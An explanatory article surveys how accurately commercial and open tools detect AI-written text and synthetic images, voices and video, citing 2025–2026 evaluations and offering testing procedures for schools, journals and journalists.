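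These are the company's own figures, and the test documents came from the same sources as the training documents. When Emi and Spero left all emails out of the training set, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails as AI-written, 40 times the overall rate. Only 23,000 of the 28 million documents were student writing, so a low average error rate in 2024 was not strong evidence that the classifier rarely made mistakes on students' work.

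GPTZero, another commercial detector, began by measuring perplexity and burstiness. In *GPTZero*, a paper from the company, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe the current version as a trained classifier too. It labels a document "Human", "AI" or "Mixed" and scores each sentence separately. The company also trains it on AI text that other software has reworded to escape detection.

### Epoch AI's test of three detectors

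In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established authors, divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. All were written before 2022, so they almost certainly contained no text from a language model.

Epoch AI then had three leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write two passages for each author. For the first, the model read five of the author's passages and wrote a new one in the same style. For the second, it received only a short prompt on the same topic, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. This gave 297 passages of each kind. Epoch AI removed titles and headings so that the detectors could not rely on formatting.

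| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI with a plain prompt, missed | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| AI imitating an author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitated blogs, missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitated fiction, missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitated scientific writing, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |
| Imitations by Claude, missed | 5% | 8% | 12% |
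| Imitations by GPT-5.5, missed | 5% | 10% | 27% |
| Imitations by Gemini, missed | 20% | 14% | 14% |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were in fiction. It wrongly flagged about 10% of the fiction and 1% of the rest. Pangram's misses were concentrated in Gemini's scientific imitations. It missed 16 of those 33 passages, or 48%, although with so few passages the true rate could be from about 30% to 65%. Scientific writing may be the hardest to judge because its conventions leave authors less room for a personal style.

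Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" verdict on an AI passage as a miss, because no passage was mixed. Counting it as a detection would reduce the miss rate for imitations to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero. Imitation takes no special skill, only a few samples of someone's writing. The test did not cover paraphrasing tools or editing by hand.

### Fixing the tolerated error first

An earlier and larger test, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), gave similar results for Pangram. It used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and CVs, and a matching set written by each of four models. In the table, a text counts as flagged if it scored above 0.5, and the last column gives the range across the four models.

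| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| RoBERTa, an open detector | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa missed little AI text only because it flagged almost everything. GPTZero wrongly flagged human text more often than Originality.ai in this test but less often in Epoch AI's, so one test's ranking may not hold for other texts or later versions of the detectors.

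A score of 0.5 can mean different things on different detectors, so Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution first decide the highest false positive rate it can tolerate, which they call a policy cap. The institution then sets each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compares how much AI text each detector misses.

In one test, Pangram was the only detector that could keep its false positive rate (the share of human-written texts flagged as AI) at or below 0.5% without missing much more AI text. GPTZero's rate stayed at 0.7% at any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1. When such a detector wrongly flags a person's writing, it gives that writing a very high score, so a high score gives little reassurance that the flag is right.

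Short texts give a detector less evidence. For texts under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate rose as high as 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and GPTZero's reached 3.3%.

### What a test with no errors can prove

Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but their true false positive rates could still be above zero. If a detector's true rate is *f*, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent human texts is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

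*f* ≈ 3/*n*.

The rule of three divides three by the number of passages tested to estimate the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with an error-free test, at 95% confidence. For 495 passages that rate is about 0.6%, so Epoch AI's test alone cannot show that either detector meets a 0.5% cap. A detector with a true error rate of exactly 0.5% would complete the test without an error about 8% of the time.

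The rule assumes that the passages are independent, but each author supplied five, sometimes with more than one from the same work. In the extreme case, if all five always got the same verdict, the test would effectively have 99 cases, and the limit would rise to 3%.

Other tests also found no false positives for Pangram. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, checked 306 academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Reagle, in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, checked 278 responses his students had written before ChatGPT. The largest test, in *IdeaLens* (2026), used 10,000 web pages from April 2019.

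| Test of Pangram | Human texts | Flagged | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagle | 278 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |
| *IdeaLens* | 10,000 | 0 | 0.03% |

The last two results are well within a 0.5% cap, but only for the kinds of text tested. Most of these texts were also public. Pangram trains on old public text labelled as human, so its training data may include some of the test passages, and unpublished writing would be a fairer test.

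### The University of Florida study

University of Florida researchers reached a much harsher verdict in *Watching the detectors* (2026). They took about 6,000 papers submitted to leading computer security conferences before ChatGPT's release, had language models write a clone of each, and ran both sets through the five most popular commercial detectors. The detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0.05% (about three human papers wrongly flagged) to 68.6% (about 4,100), and their false negative rates ranged from 0.3% to 99.6%.

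*AI Wrote My Paper and All I Got Was This False Negative*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, tested five commercial detectors on papers written by AI models (FICS Research, *Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High-Stakes Environments*, 2026). Two of the five did well at first, but the detectors missed far more of the papers when the models rewrote them with more complex vocabulary. The researchers concluded that the tools were "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts".

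Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of detectors. Jabarian and Imas recommend one product, while the Florida team judged the market as a whole, including tools that hardly work. The best results in the two studies are similar, since a false positive rate of 0.05% would easily meet a 0.5% cap. A buyer who picks a popular detector without testing it could get one that works well or one that hardly works.

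The studies also differed in how the AI text was disguised, if at all. Most of the AI text in Jabarian and Imas's test came from models that weren't told to avoid detection. When they used StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewords AI text to escape detectors, GPTZero missed about half or more of most kinds of text, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. But when Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, both GPTZero and a later version of Pangram missed more than 96% of the AI text. A detector's success against one humanizer is therefore poor evidence that it will work against others.

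Cruder tricks to evade detection, such as inserting invisible characters, work less well. In the tests reported in *IdeaLens*, Pangram 4 still caught 99.6% of AI texts altered this way.

Evasion mainly increases false negatives. A flag from a detector with a very low false positive rate can therefore still be good evidence that a model produced much of the wording, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a person wrote it, particularly if the writer had a reason to hide AI use. This matters for estimating how much academic writing comes from AI, which Patrick Traynor, one of the Florida researchers, thinks current tools cannot do reliably.

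### Writers working in a second language

The best-known evidence of bias against non-native English speakers comes from a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL (English test) essays by non-native speakers. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and that 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. After an AI model reworded the essays, the average fell to 11.6%.

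*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) attributes the bias to the detectors' reliance on perplexity. People writing in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, which are easy to predict. This also explains why richer vocabulary made the essays less likely to be flagged as AI-written, and later helped the Florida team's AI papers escape detection.

Trained classifiers can learn that simple English is not a sign of AI if their training data includes enough simple English written by people. Pangram's training data included 165,000 documents by people writing English as a second language. In the company's own tests, it wrongly flagged as AI-written none of 91 TOEFL essays, none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by undergraduates in Asia. The two larger sets are more convincing than the TOEFL result, because finding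 no errors in 91 essays is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 3.3%.

Independent evidence is more limited. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 open detectors on the pre-ChatGPT documents in a collection of 135,389 texts by non-native speakers, mostly academic. The collection came from an editing company that employs one of the researchers. Four detectors based on simple measures of predictability each flagged at least 99.8% of the tested documents as AI-written, while Binoculars flagged almost none. Binoculars also relies on predictability, so methods of this kind need not have this bias.

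A human editor's corrections raised the false positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered that of another, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it cannot show how much of the error is due to bias. RoBERTa flagged 93% of these documents, but it also flagged 95% of the general human text in Jabarian and Imas's test, so it is a bad detector for human writing in general. Park and colleagues did not test commercial detectors.

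Other groups may face higher error rates too. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors flagged liberal political writing as AI-generated more often than conservative writing. Some critics argue that detectors are biased against African writers who learned a formal style of English. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) cites a test in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles published in the *Pan African Review* before 2024. This result is evidence against a large bias in Pangram, but it is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 2%.

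The 2023 figures are therefore out of date for at least one leading commercial detector, but they still show what can happen when a school uses an old or free tool.

### Text that a person and a model wrote together

Most tests compare purely human text with purely AI text, but many people write a draft and ask a model to improve it. Karr and colleagues studied this with 642 abstracts, half from 2013 to 2015 and half from 2023 to 2025. They had Gemini 3 Flash either polish each abstract or write a new one from the full article.

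| Version of the older abstracts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Polished by AI | 64% | 38% |
| Newly written by AI | 97% | 84% |

Pangram flagged 80% of the polished versions of the recent abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 49%. These flags were correct in that a model had changed the wording, but they did not show who had done the research or worked out the argument. An honest author who had a model polish a draft would be much more likely to be flagged than a cheat who generated everything and ran it through Undetectable AI.

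The polishing was fairly heavy, since the prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human. Lighter edits, such as correcting a few commas, might cause fewer flags. The researchers also did not check whether the humanizer had preserved the scientific meaning, so an abstract that escaped detection may no longer have made sense.

Pangram also flagged 15% of the recent abstracts in their original form, from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Nobody knows which of their authors had used AI. False positives alone are unlikely to explain these results, because Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, which suggests a false positive rate of at most about 4% in that subject.

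GPTZero tries to separate these cases by giving polished human text its own label within the "AI" category. The label may help a reader ask better questions, but the boundary is hard to draw. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites research showing that detectors do badly when the author changes often, the passages are short, or a person has edited the AI sentences.

### Detectors in accusations

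People increasingly use detectors to accuse writers in public. Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram has been credited with helping to end a lucrative book deal and exposing AI use at The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. In October 2026 a novelist accused the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing of generating the winning story with AI. The dispute prompted Emily's newsletter post *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), which discusses what a detector's accuracy means for a single text. As with students' essays, a detector's error rate can be low on average but much higher for some writers.

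Accusers also misread the scores. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer complains that many people take "100% AI" to mean that Pangram is completely certain, when the number is its estimate of how much of the text is AI-generated. Pangram reports its confidence in a separate rating.

Agreement among several detectors that a text is AI-written is weaker evidence than it seems. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, whose prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. She said she had written it all herself. Like paired chatbot filters, detectors tend to make the same mistakes, because they often respond to the same features of a person's style. In the 2023 TOEFL test, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays. If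 their errors had been independent, at the same average rate, only about three essays would have been flagged by all seven.

### A procedure for a school or journal

A school or journal should first test a detector on its own human-written texts. Work from before November 2022 is best, with one text per writer, and it should match the length and subjects of the work the detector will check. Unpublished texts are preferable because the detector is less likely to have trained on them. Recent essays written under supervision can show whether the results still hold for today's students. Karr and colleagues add that institutions need to check privacy law before uploading students' work to an outside company.

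The institution should also decide the highest false positive rate it will accept before it sees the results. The table lists roughly how many independent human-written texts the institution needs to test to show, with 95% confidence, that a detector stays within a given limit.

| Limit | Texts needed if none is flagged | Texts needed if one is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 |
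| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |

If it uses some of these texts to adjust the threshold, it needs new ones for the final test. It should check the results separately for second-language writers and for each subject. Such a test can be cheap. Reagle paid Pangram around $30 to check 578 short responses.

The institution should then generate some AI texts on its own assignments, with plain prompts, with imitation and with a humanizer, to measure how many the detector misses. Even if the detector does well in testing, the share of its flags that are wrong depends on how many writers use AI, as in the earlier example of university essays.

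A flag from a detector should start an inquiry, and Emi and Spero themselves warn against using Pangram as the sole judge of academic misconduct. A teacher can ask for drafts and version history, then talk with the student about the essay's argument and sources. None of these is conclusive alone, since someone can type out an AI essay by hand and an honest student may have kept no drafts. Teachers should be especially careful with individual highlighted sentences. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) cites false positive rates from Turnitin, a detector used by many universities, of under 1% for whole documents but up to 4% for sentences. At 4%, the detector would wrongly highlight two sentences on average in an honest 50-sentence essay.

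Journals and teachers need to set rules on mixed authorship before they check any text. If a journal allows authors to polish their English with AI, detectors will flag so much polished text that a flag is almost no evidence of a breach. The journal can instead ask authors to disclose how they used AI and to keep their unpolished draft. If a teacher forbids all AI writing in an assignment, a flag is more relevant, but the student still needs a chance to explain it.

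Companies can update detectors without notice, as they can chatbot filters, so institutions need to repeat the tests. Jabarian and Imas call for regular audits with published results, according to Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?*

Enforcement also has drawbacks. The share of sampled responses that Pangram flagged in Reagle's course reached 42% in autumn 2025. The next term, he told students he was checking everything, required version histories and gave AI-written responses a zero. The share fell to 6%, but he does not know whether students stopped using AI or got better at hiding it. Unusually many students dropped his courses that year, and his teaching ratings for the spring were his lowest since at least 2019. He now plans to stop requiring well-written responses and to give more quizzes in class.

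## Judging whether an image, recording or video is synthetic

Images, recordings and videos contain far more data than a typical text, so a generator has more places to leave traces. Detectors that look for these traces can be very accurate on the generators they were trained on, but they often fail on newer ones or after a social network has compressed the file.

### What detectors look for

Many image generators build a picture on a small grid and then enlarge it. Enlarging creates regular relationships between neighbouring pixels that a camera does not produce. To expose them, a detector can shrink an image *x* to half its size, enlarge it again and subtract the result from the original:

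residual = *x* − enlarge(shrink(*x*)).

A detector can cancel out most of the scene, leaving the fine detail, where traces of generation are easier to find. It can also use a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine texture. In generated images, some frequencies may be unusually strong or weak. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, combined both approaches. Their detector was 80.9% accurate with pixel measurements alone, 70.6% with frequencies alone and 88.5% with both.

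Other clues come from the scene itself. Shadows cast by one lamp should all point back to it, and the parallel edges of a building should converge towards a single point. Generators learn what pictures look like rather than the rules of perspective, so they sometimes get both wrong. These errors survive compression better than pixel traces do, but they are becoming rarer.

In a generated video, an earring may change shape between frames, or skin texture may flicker. Lips should close for the sounds "b", "m" and "p", so open lips at those moments suggest someone has replaced the audio. For voices, software measures how strong each frequency is over time. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, compared 36 measurements of real and fake speech. Only four differed greatly between the two, all of them measures of the first formant, the lowest main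 resonance of the vocal tract.

A detector can also learn how one person's face moves when they speak. *ExposeAnyone* (2026) tested this method on videos that OpenAI's Sora 2 generated of three well-known people. The method reached an average AUC of 0.94, while earlier detectors failed. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method suits politicians and celebrities, because it needs genuine footage of the person.

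### How a detector learns the wrong thing

Developers train most detectors the way they train text classifiers, by showing a neural network labelled examples of genuine and fake material. The network uses whatever separates the two groups. If all the genuine photographs are compressed JPEG files and all the generated ones are not, it can score perfectly by recognising JPEG compression, and then it will fail on a compressed fake.

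To prevent this, Ding and colleagues saved every image as a JPEG, removed the metadata and matched the subjects of the real and generated images. A network can still learn quirks of the generators in its training set, which newer generators may not share.

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, showed how badly detectors can perform on material found online. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. They ran open detectors on this material and compared the results with those from the detectors' original test sets. The table shows the average for three detectors in each medium and the accuracy of the best commercial tool.

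| Medium | Average AUC, original tests | Average AUC, material found online | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 82% |

The open detectors did little better than guessing. Chandra and colleagues estimated from the agreement between their own labellers that trained analysts would be at least 90% accurate, and no commercial tool reached that level. The commercial detectors' result on audio is probably too favourable, because when the team could not trace a recording's source, it labelled the recording fake only if people heard signs of a fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

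### Tests on current images

The *AIGI-26* test set has 126,600 real images and as many generated ones, from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. Ding and colleagues ran 15 open detectors on it as published. Accuracy ranged from 39% to 55%, and twelve of the detectors caught fewer than 12% of the generated images. Changing the score threshold for labelling an image as generated would not have helped much, because the detectors gave real and generated images similar scores.

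The researchers then retrained the detectors on 12,660 of the images and tested them on the rest, as well as on two other recent collections, DailyBench and Treasure-37. The table gives accuracy for three of these detectors and for MAFDNet, the researchers' own detector.

| Detector | As published | Retrained | Retrained, on DailyBench | Retrained, on Treasure-37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNND (2020) | 52.8% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 68.0% |
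| AIDE (2025) | 49.7% | 87.1% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| LTD (2026) | 50.0% | 87.1% | 51.9% | 66.3% |
| MAFDNet (2026) | Not applicable | 88.5% | 69.8% | 68.3% |

Retraining worked well on images from the same 26 generators, but much of the gain disappeared on the other collections. LTD caught 94% of the fakes in DailyBench only because it flagged nearly every image, including 90% of the real ones. An open detector therefore needs frequent retraining, and even then its developer should not expect the same accuracy on other collections.

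Commercial tools do better, though their results vary widely. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 political images that had circulated on social media, about 86% of them fake. The best academic detector had an AUC of 0.75, while four of the nine commercial tools exceeded 0.94. Reality Defender missed 5.5% of the fakes and Hive missed 18.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached an AUC of 0.97, but some chatbots can search the web, so it may have found fact-checks of well-known fakes.

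A harder test, *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, July 2026), ran 36 systems on 79 fakes and 21 real photographs chosen to expose different weaknesses. Neural Defend caught 99% of the fakes but flagged three of the real photographs. Reality Defender caught 84% and flagged two. The other three commercial tools flagged no real photographs but caught only 25% to 35% of the fakes. The best chatbot, Gemini, caught 52%.

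Some of these misses came from badly chosen thresholds. Hive caught only 30% of the fakes, but its AUC was 0.90, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. The test included only 21 real photographs, which is too few to establish false positive rates. A tool that wrongly flags 13% of real photographs would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Accuracy is also a poor measure when most items are fake. In this test, a program that labelled everything fake would have scored 79%, more than most of the systems tested.

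### Tests on current video

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested videos of a single person speaking in public. They started with 271 real clips, had a model describe each one, and used the descriptions or the clips' first frames to make 2,420 matching fakes with seven recent generators. They cut every clip to five seconds, saved all of them in the same format and removed the sound.

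Nine open detectors had AUCs of 0.44 to 0.70, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on an older set made mostly by altering faces. Average scores also hid large differences between generators. One detector had an AUC of 0.93 on clips that Alibaba's Wan 2.2 generated from text, but 0.27 on clips from Google's Veo 3.1. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the detector usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real clips.

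Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips from one generator at a time. Training on HunyuanVideo raised its AUC on clips from xAI's Grok Imagine from 0.67 to 0.97, but did not help with Kling 3.0. Training on LTX 2.3 slightly lowered the average AUC. Developers therefore cannot assume that new training data will help, and should test on generators left out of training.

Lin and colleagues tested three commercial detectors on 173 political videos. The tools' accuracy ranged from 45% to 77%, below the 82% they would have reached by labelling every video fake. One of the tools, Hive, missed 66% of the fake videos. Most of these videos dated from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how the tools would do on videos from the latest generators.

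### Tests on current voices

Podonos, a company that evaluates speech software, ranks voice detectors on its *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. The benchmark uses 4,524 short English clips in six file formats, half real and half from modern voice-cloning systems, and Podonos keeps the correct answers secret. By October 29, 2026, the benchmark covered 28 detectors. The table gives selected results, as reproduced in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* by Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who work for the company in first place.

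| Detector | Type | Real speech wrongly flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | Commercial | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| deetech.ai | Commercial | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | Commercial | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Pindrop | Commercial | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | Commercial | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 53.7% | 3.6% |
| pellav2 | Commercial, downloadable | 5.5% | 2.8% |
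| NII AntiDeepfake | Open | 0.4% | 58.6% |
| AASIST | Open | 52.6% | 51.1% |

Reality Defender did well on images and badly on voices, so a buyer should test a company's tools separately for each medium. The figures for Reality Defender and Hive date from May, and newer versions may be better. Four of the ten open detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, a collection of synthetic speech that predates modern voice cloning, and one of these four labelled every clip fake.

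The top scores probably overstate how well the tools work in practice. The real speech comes from three public collections that developers may well have used for training. Vendors now run the clips through their own systems and send in the answers. Under rules introduced in October, they see their score before deciding whether to publish it. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 systems on 14 datasets and found that many had high error rates on unfamiliar material.

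### What people can see and hear

People do not identify synthetic media well either. Shykula and colleagues had about 118 student volunteers, mostly from technical universities, judge silent clips. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* collected 35,532 judgments of speech from 1,768 people in 2026 and compared them with results from 2021.

| Material | Genuine items recognised | Fakes recognised |
|---|---|---|
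| Video, 2026 | 76.0% | 52.6% |
| Speech, 2021 | 72.7% | 72.9% |
| Speech, 2026 | 64.1% | 71.2% |

The volunteers identified as fake only 25% of the clips that LTX 2.3 had made from the first frame of a real video. They also called 24% of the real videos fake, so they seem to have seen no signs that distinguished these fakes from real videos. Three detectors did comparatively well on the same clips, with AUCs of about 0.80 to 0.84. Software and people evidently rely on different signs, which is a reason to use both.

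Familiarity with a voice offers little protection against being fooled by a clone. In an experiment described in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), people accepted a clone as the same speaker about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they answered correctly about 60% of the time.

### What lowers accuracy

Resizing and compression destroy fine detail, which contains many of the traces left by image generation. *REALIS* (2026) reports that distorting images lowered the average AUC of ready-made detectors from 0.72 to 0.54, and that of detectors trained on its own collection from 0.87 to 0.65. Lin and colleagues found that compressing or blurring their political images had little effect on detector performance, probably because social networks had already done the same.

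Telephone calls cause a similar problem for voice detectors because they compress speech. Sukhdeve and colleagues measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. On speech with unfamiliar compression, it rose from 9.5% to 23.5% for a detector using all 36 measurements, and from 17.0% to 22.9% for one using only the four formant measurements. Adding the other 32 measurements therefore didn't reduce errors on this speech.

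Compression can also make genuine speech seem fake. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found that two compression methods, at low data rates, mainly made genuine speech harder to recognise as genuine.

Chandra and colleagues looked for features that made errors more common. For detectors retrained on part of the collection, the table shows how much lower accuracy was on items with each feature than on other items of the same kind.

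| Feature | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Music behind the voice | 17.9% |
| Speech in a language other than English | 7.2% |
| Text over an image | 9% |
| Video with both real and altered faces | 16.9% |
| Video with altered objects, places or bodies | 35.5% |

Music is a particular concern because anyone can add it, and it raised the share of missed fakes by 26%. Altered objects and places in videos are hard to detect because most video detectors examine only faces. Small edits to photographs are also hard to detect because a score for the whole image mostly reflects the unchanged parts. Deshmukh and colleagues consider phone edits of real scenes the hardest kind of fake in their collection.

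Detectors may also be less accurate for people who are rare in the training data. *DeepFense*, which presents a toolkit for voice detectors, reports severe biases by language, speaker's gender and audio quality. Chandra and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy by skin colour for images, but the image detectors in their study were so inaccurate that a difference could have been missed.

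### Impersonation during a call

A journalist can spend a day checking a suspicious recording, but someone who gets a call from a supposed daughter asking for money has perhaps a minute to decide whether the voice is real. People cannot reliably detect a cloned voice by listening. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners judged 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and did worse than guessing. They relied on pauses, hesitations and emotion, all of which voice-cloning software can now imitate.

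A detector used during a phone call has to work quickly and with little speech. According to Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, Reality Defender rejected clips shorter than 1.5 seconds and took longer to process a clip than to play it. The makers of several newer tools report processing times of a fraction of a second, but these tools still need to collect enough speech first. Podonos has made telephone versions of its test, but Selvarajan and colleagues report that no results were available yet.

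Repeated checks also add up. If a detector scores every five seconds of a ten-minute call, it makes 120 decisions. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and independent errors, it would wrongly flag

1 − 0.999¹²⁰ ≈ 11%

of honest calls. Requiring several flags in a row would reduce this, but it would also delay the warning.

The safest checks work whether or not anyone can detect a fake. The person called can hang up and ring back on a number they had before the call. Families can agree on a code word in advance. A company can require a second employee to confirm any unusual payment through another channel, even if the order seems to come from the chief executive. Deshmukh and colleagues mention a widely reported fraud in which impersonation on a video call cost a multinational firm tens of millions of dollars.

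These checks work equally well against a perfect clone and a human impressionist. They can still fail if the scammer controls the relative's phone account or persuades the victim there is no time to hang up. A company therefore has to make these checks compulsory, so that employees do not have to decide under pressure whether a call seems suspicious.

### One suspicious video, step by step

Suppose a 40-second video appears on X two days before an election, in which a mayor says she will close the local hospital, and a journalist has to decide whether it is real. NIST suggests combining several methods for high-stakes uses such as election security. The easiest and most conclusive checks should come first.

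The journalist saves the file, then looks for earlier copies by searching for still frames from it and for the words the mayor seems to say. Chandra and colleagues used the same approach, along with published fact-checks, to label their collection. Finding the full speech with different words would settle the question. Here the search finds only a slightly sharper copy, posted an hour earlier, so the journalist examines that copy instead.

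**Provenance record.** The file has none. X or an earlier platform may have removed it, so this tells the journalist almost nothing.

Google's public detector finds no watermark in the picture or the sound. That is weak evidence of authenticity too, because many generators don't add one. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that none of the 145 GPT-Image-2 images it checked that were posted on X from 21 to 24 April had a watermark, compared with 15 of the 20 posted over the next two days. OpenAI was introducing its watermark at the time.

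The journalist uses more than one detector and checks the picture and the voice separately, because a forger may have changed only one. Two video detectors flag nothing, while two of three voice detectors flag the speech. The journalist then runs the voice detectors on ten genuine speeches by the mayor from the same platform. One of the two that flagged the speech in the video wrongly flags four of the genuine ones, so the journalist disregards it. The other flags none.

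Suppose this remaining detector flags 70% of fakes and 10% of genuine recordings of similar quality, and that the journalist initially thought the speech was equally likely to be fake or genuine. The detector would flag 70 out of 100 fakes and 10 out of 100 genuine recordings, so the chance that the flagged speech is fake is 70/80, or 88%. A second flag from a detector with the same error rates would raise the chance to 98% if their errors were independent, but would add nothing if they always made the same mistakes. If the first detector had not flagged the speech, the chance of a fake would still have been 25%.

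**Expert examination.** A forensic analyst finds three places where the mayor's lips stay open on a "b" or an "m". The lighting and background look normal. The journalist also asks the mayor's office and people who were at the event what the mayor said and whether anyone else filmed it. Experts can also disagree. When the head of Chandra's team rechecked a sample of videos, 6.6% of them got a different label.

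The evidence suggests that the pictures are genuine and that someone replaced the voice. The journalist could write that the speech is probably fake, explain that this rests on the lip movements and one voice detector, and add that nobody has found the original recording. If the evidence had been weaker, the right verdict would have been "unknown", a label Chandra and colleagues also used. If the journalist called the video "unverified" without giving reasons, readers could not judge how serious the doubts are.

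A video that a detector judges genuine can still mislead. It may show an old speech with a new caption, or omit a sentence that would change the speech's meaning. Detectors for synthetic media do not check for either.

### Genuine footage dismissed as fake

As fakes improve, it becomes easier for someone caught on camera to say that AI made the footage. Lawyers and researchers call the benefit of such a claim the "liar's dividend". The collection of political material that Lin and colleagues used includes genuine images that people had claimed were deepfakes.

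Listeners may already be more receptive to claims that a real recording is fake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) found that people recognised fake speech about as well as in 2021 but were much more likely to call real speech fake, and concluded that people have grown more suspicious of all recordings. Warnings that anything could be fake may therefore do harm if they don't also explain how to check.

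Detectors can help people deny real recordings. A politician, for example, can run a genuine recording through several free detectors and publish only the result that labels it fake. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 10% of genuine recordings and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would flag the recording would be 65%. Anyone who cites a detector should therefore report every tool they tried and how often each wrongly flags genuine material of the same quality.

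Detectors can also flag real photographs that have been edited with AI. If a newspaper uses an AI tool to sharpen a blurred photograph of a real event, a detector may correctly find traces of a generator, and the picture may carry a watermark. Neither shows that the event did not happen, although the tool may have invented details such as a face or a number plate. If the picture is disputed, the unedited file is the best evidence.

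People who film something important should therefore keep the original on the device and send others a copy. A signed record from the camera also helps, if there is one. Recordings of the same event from other angles help too, because a forger would have to make them all consistent.
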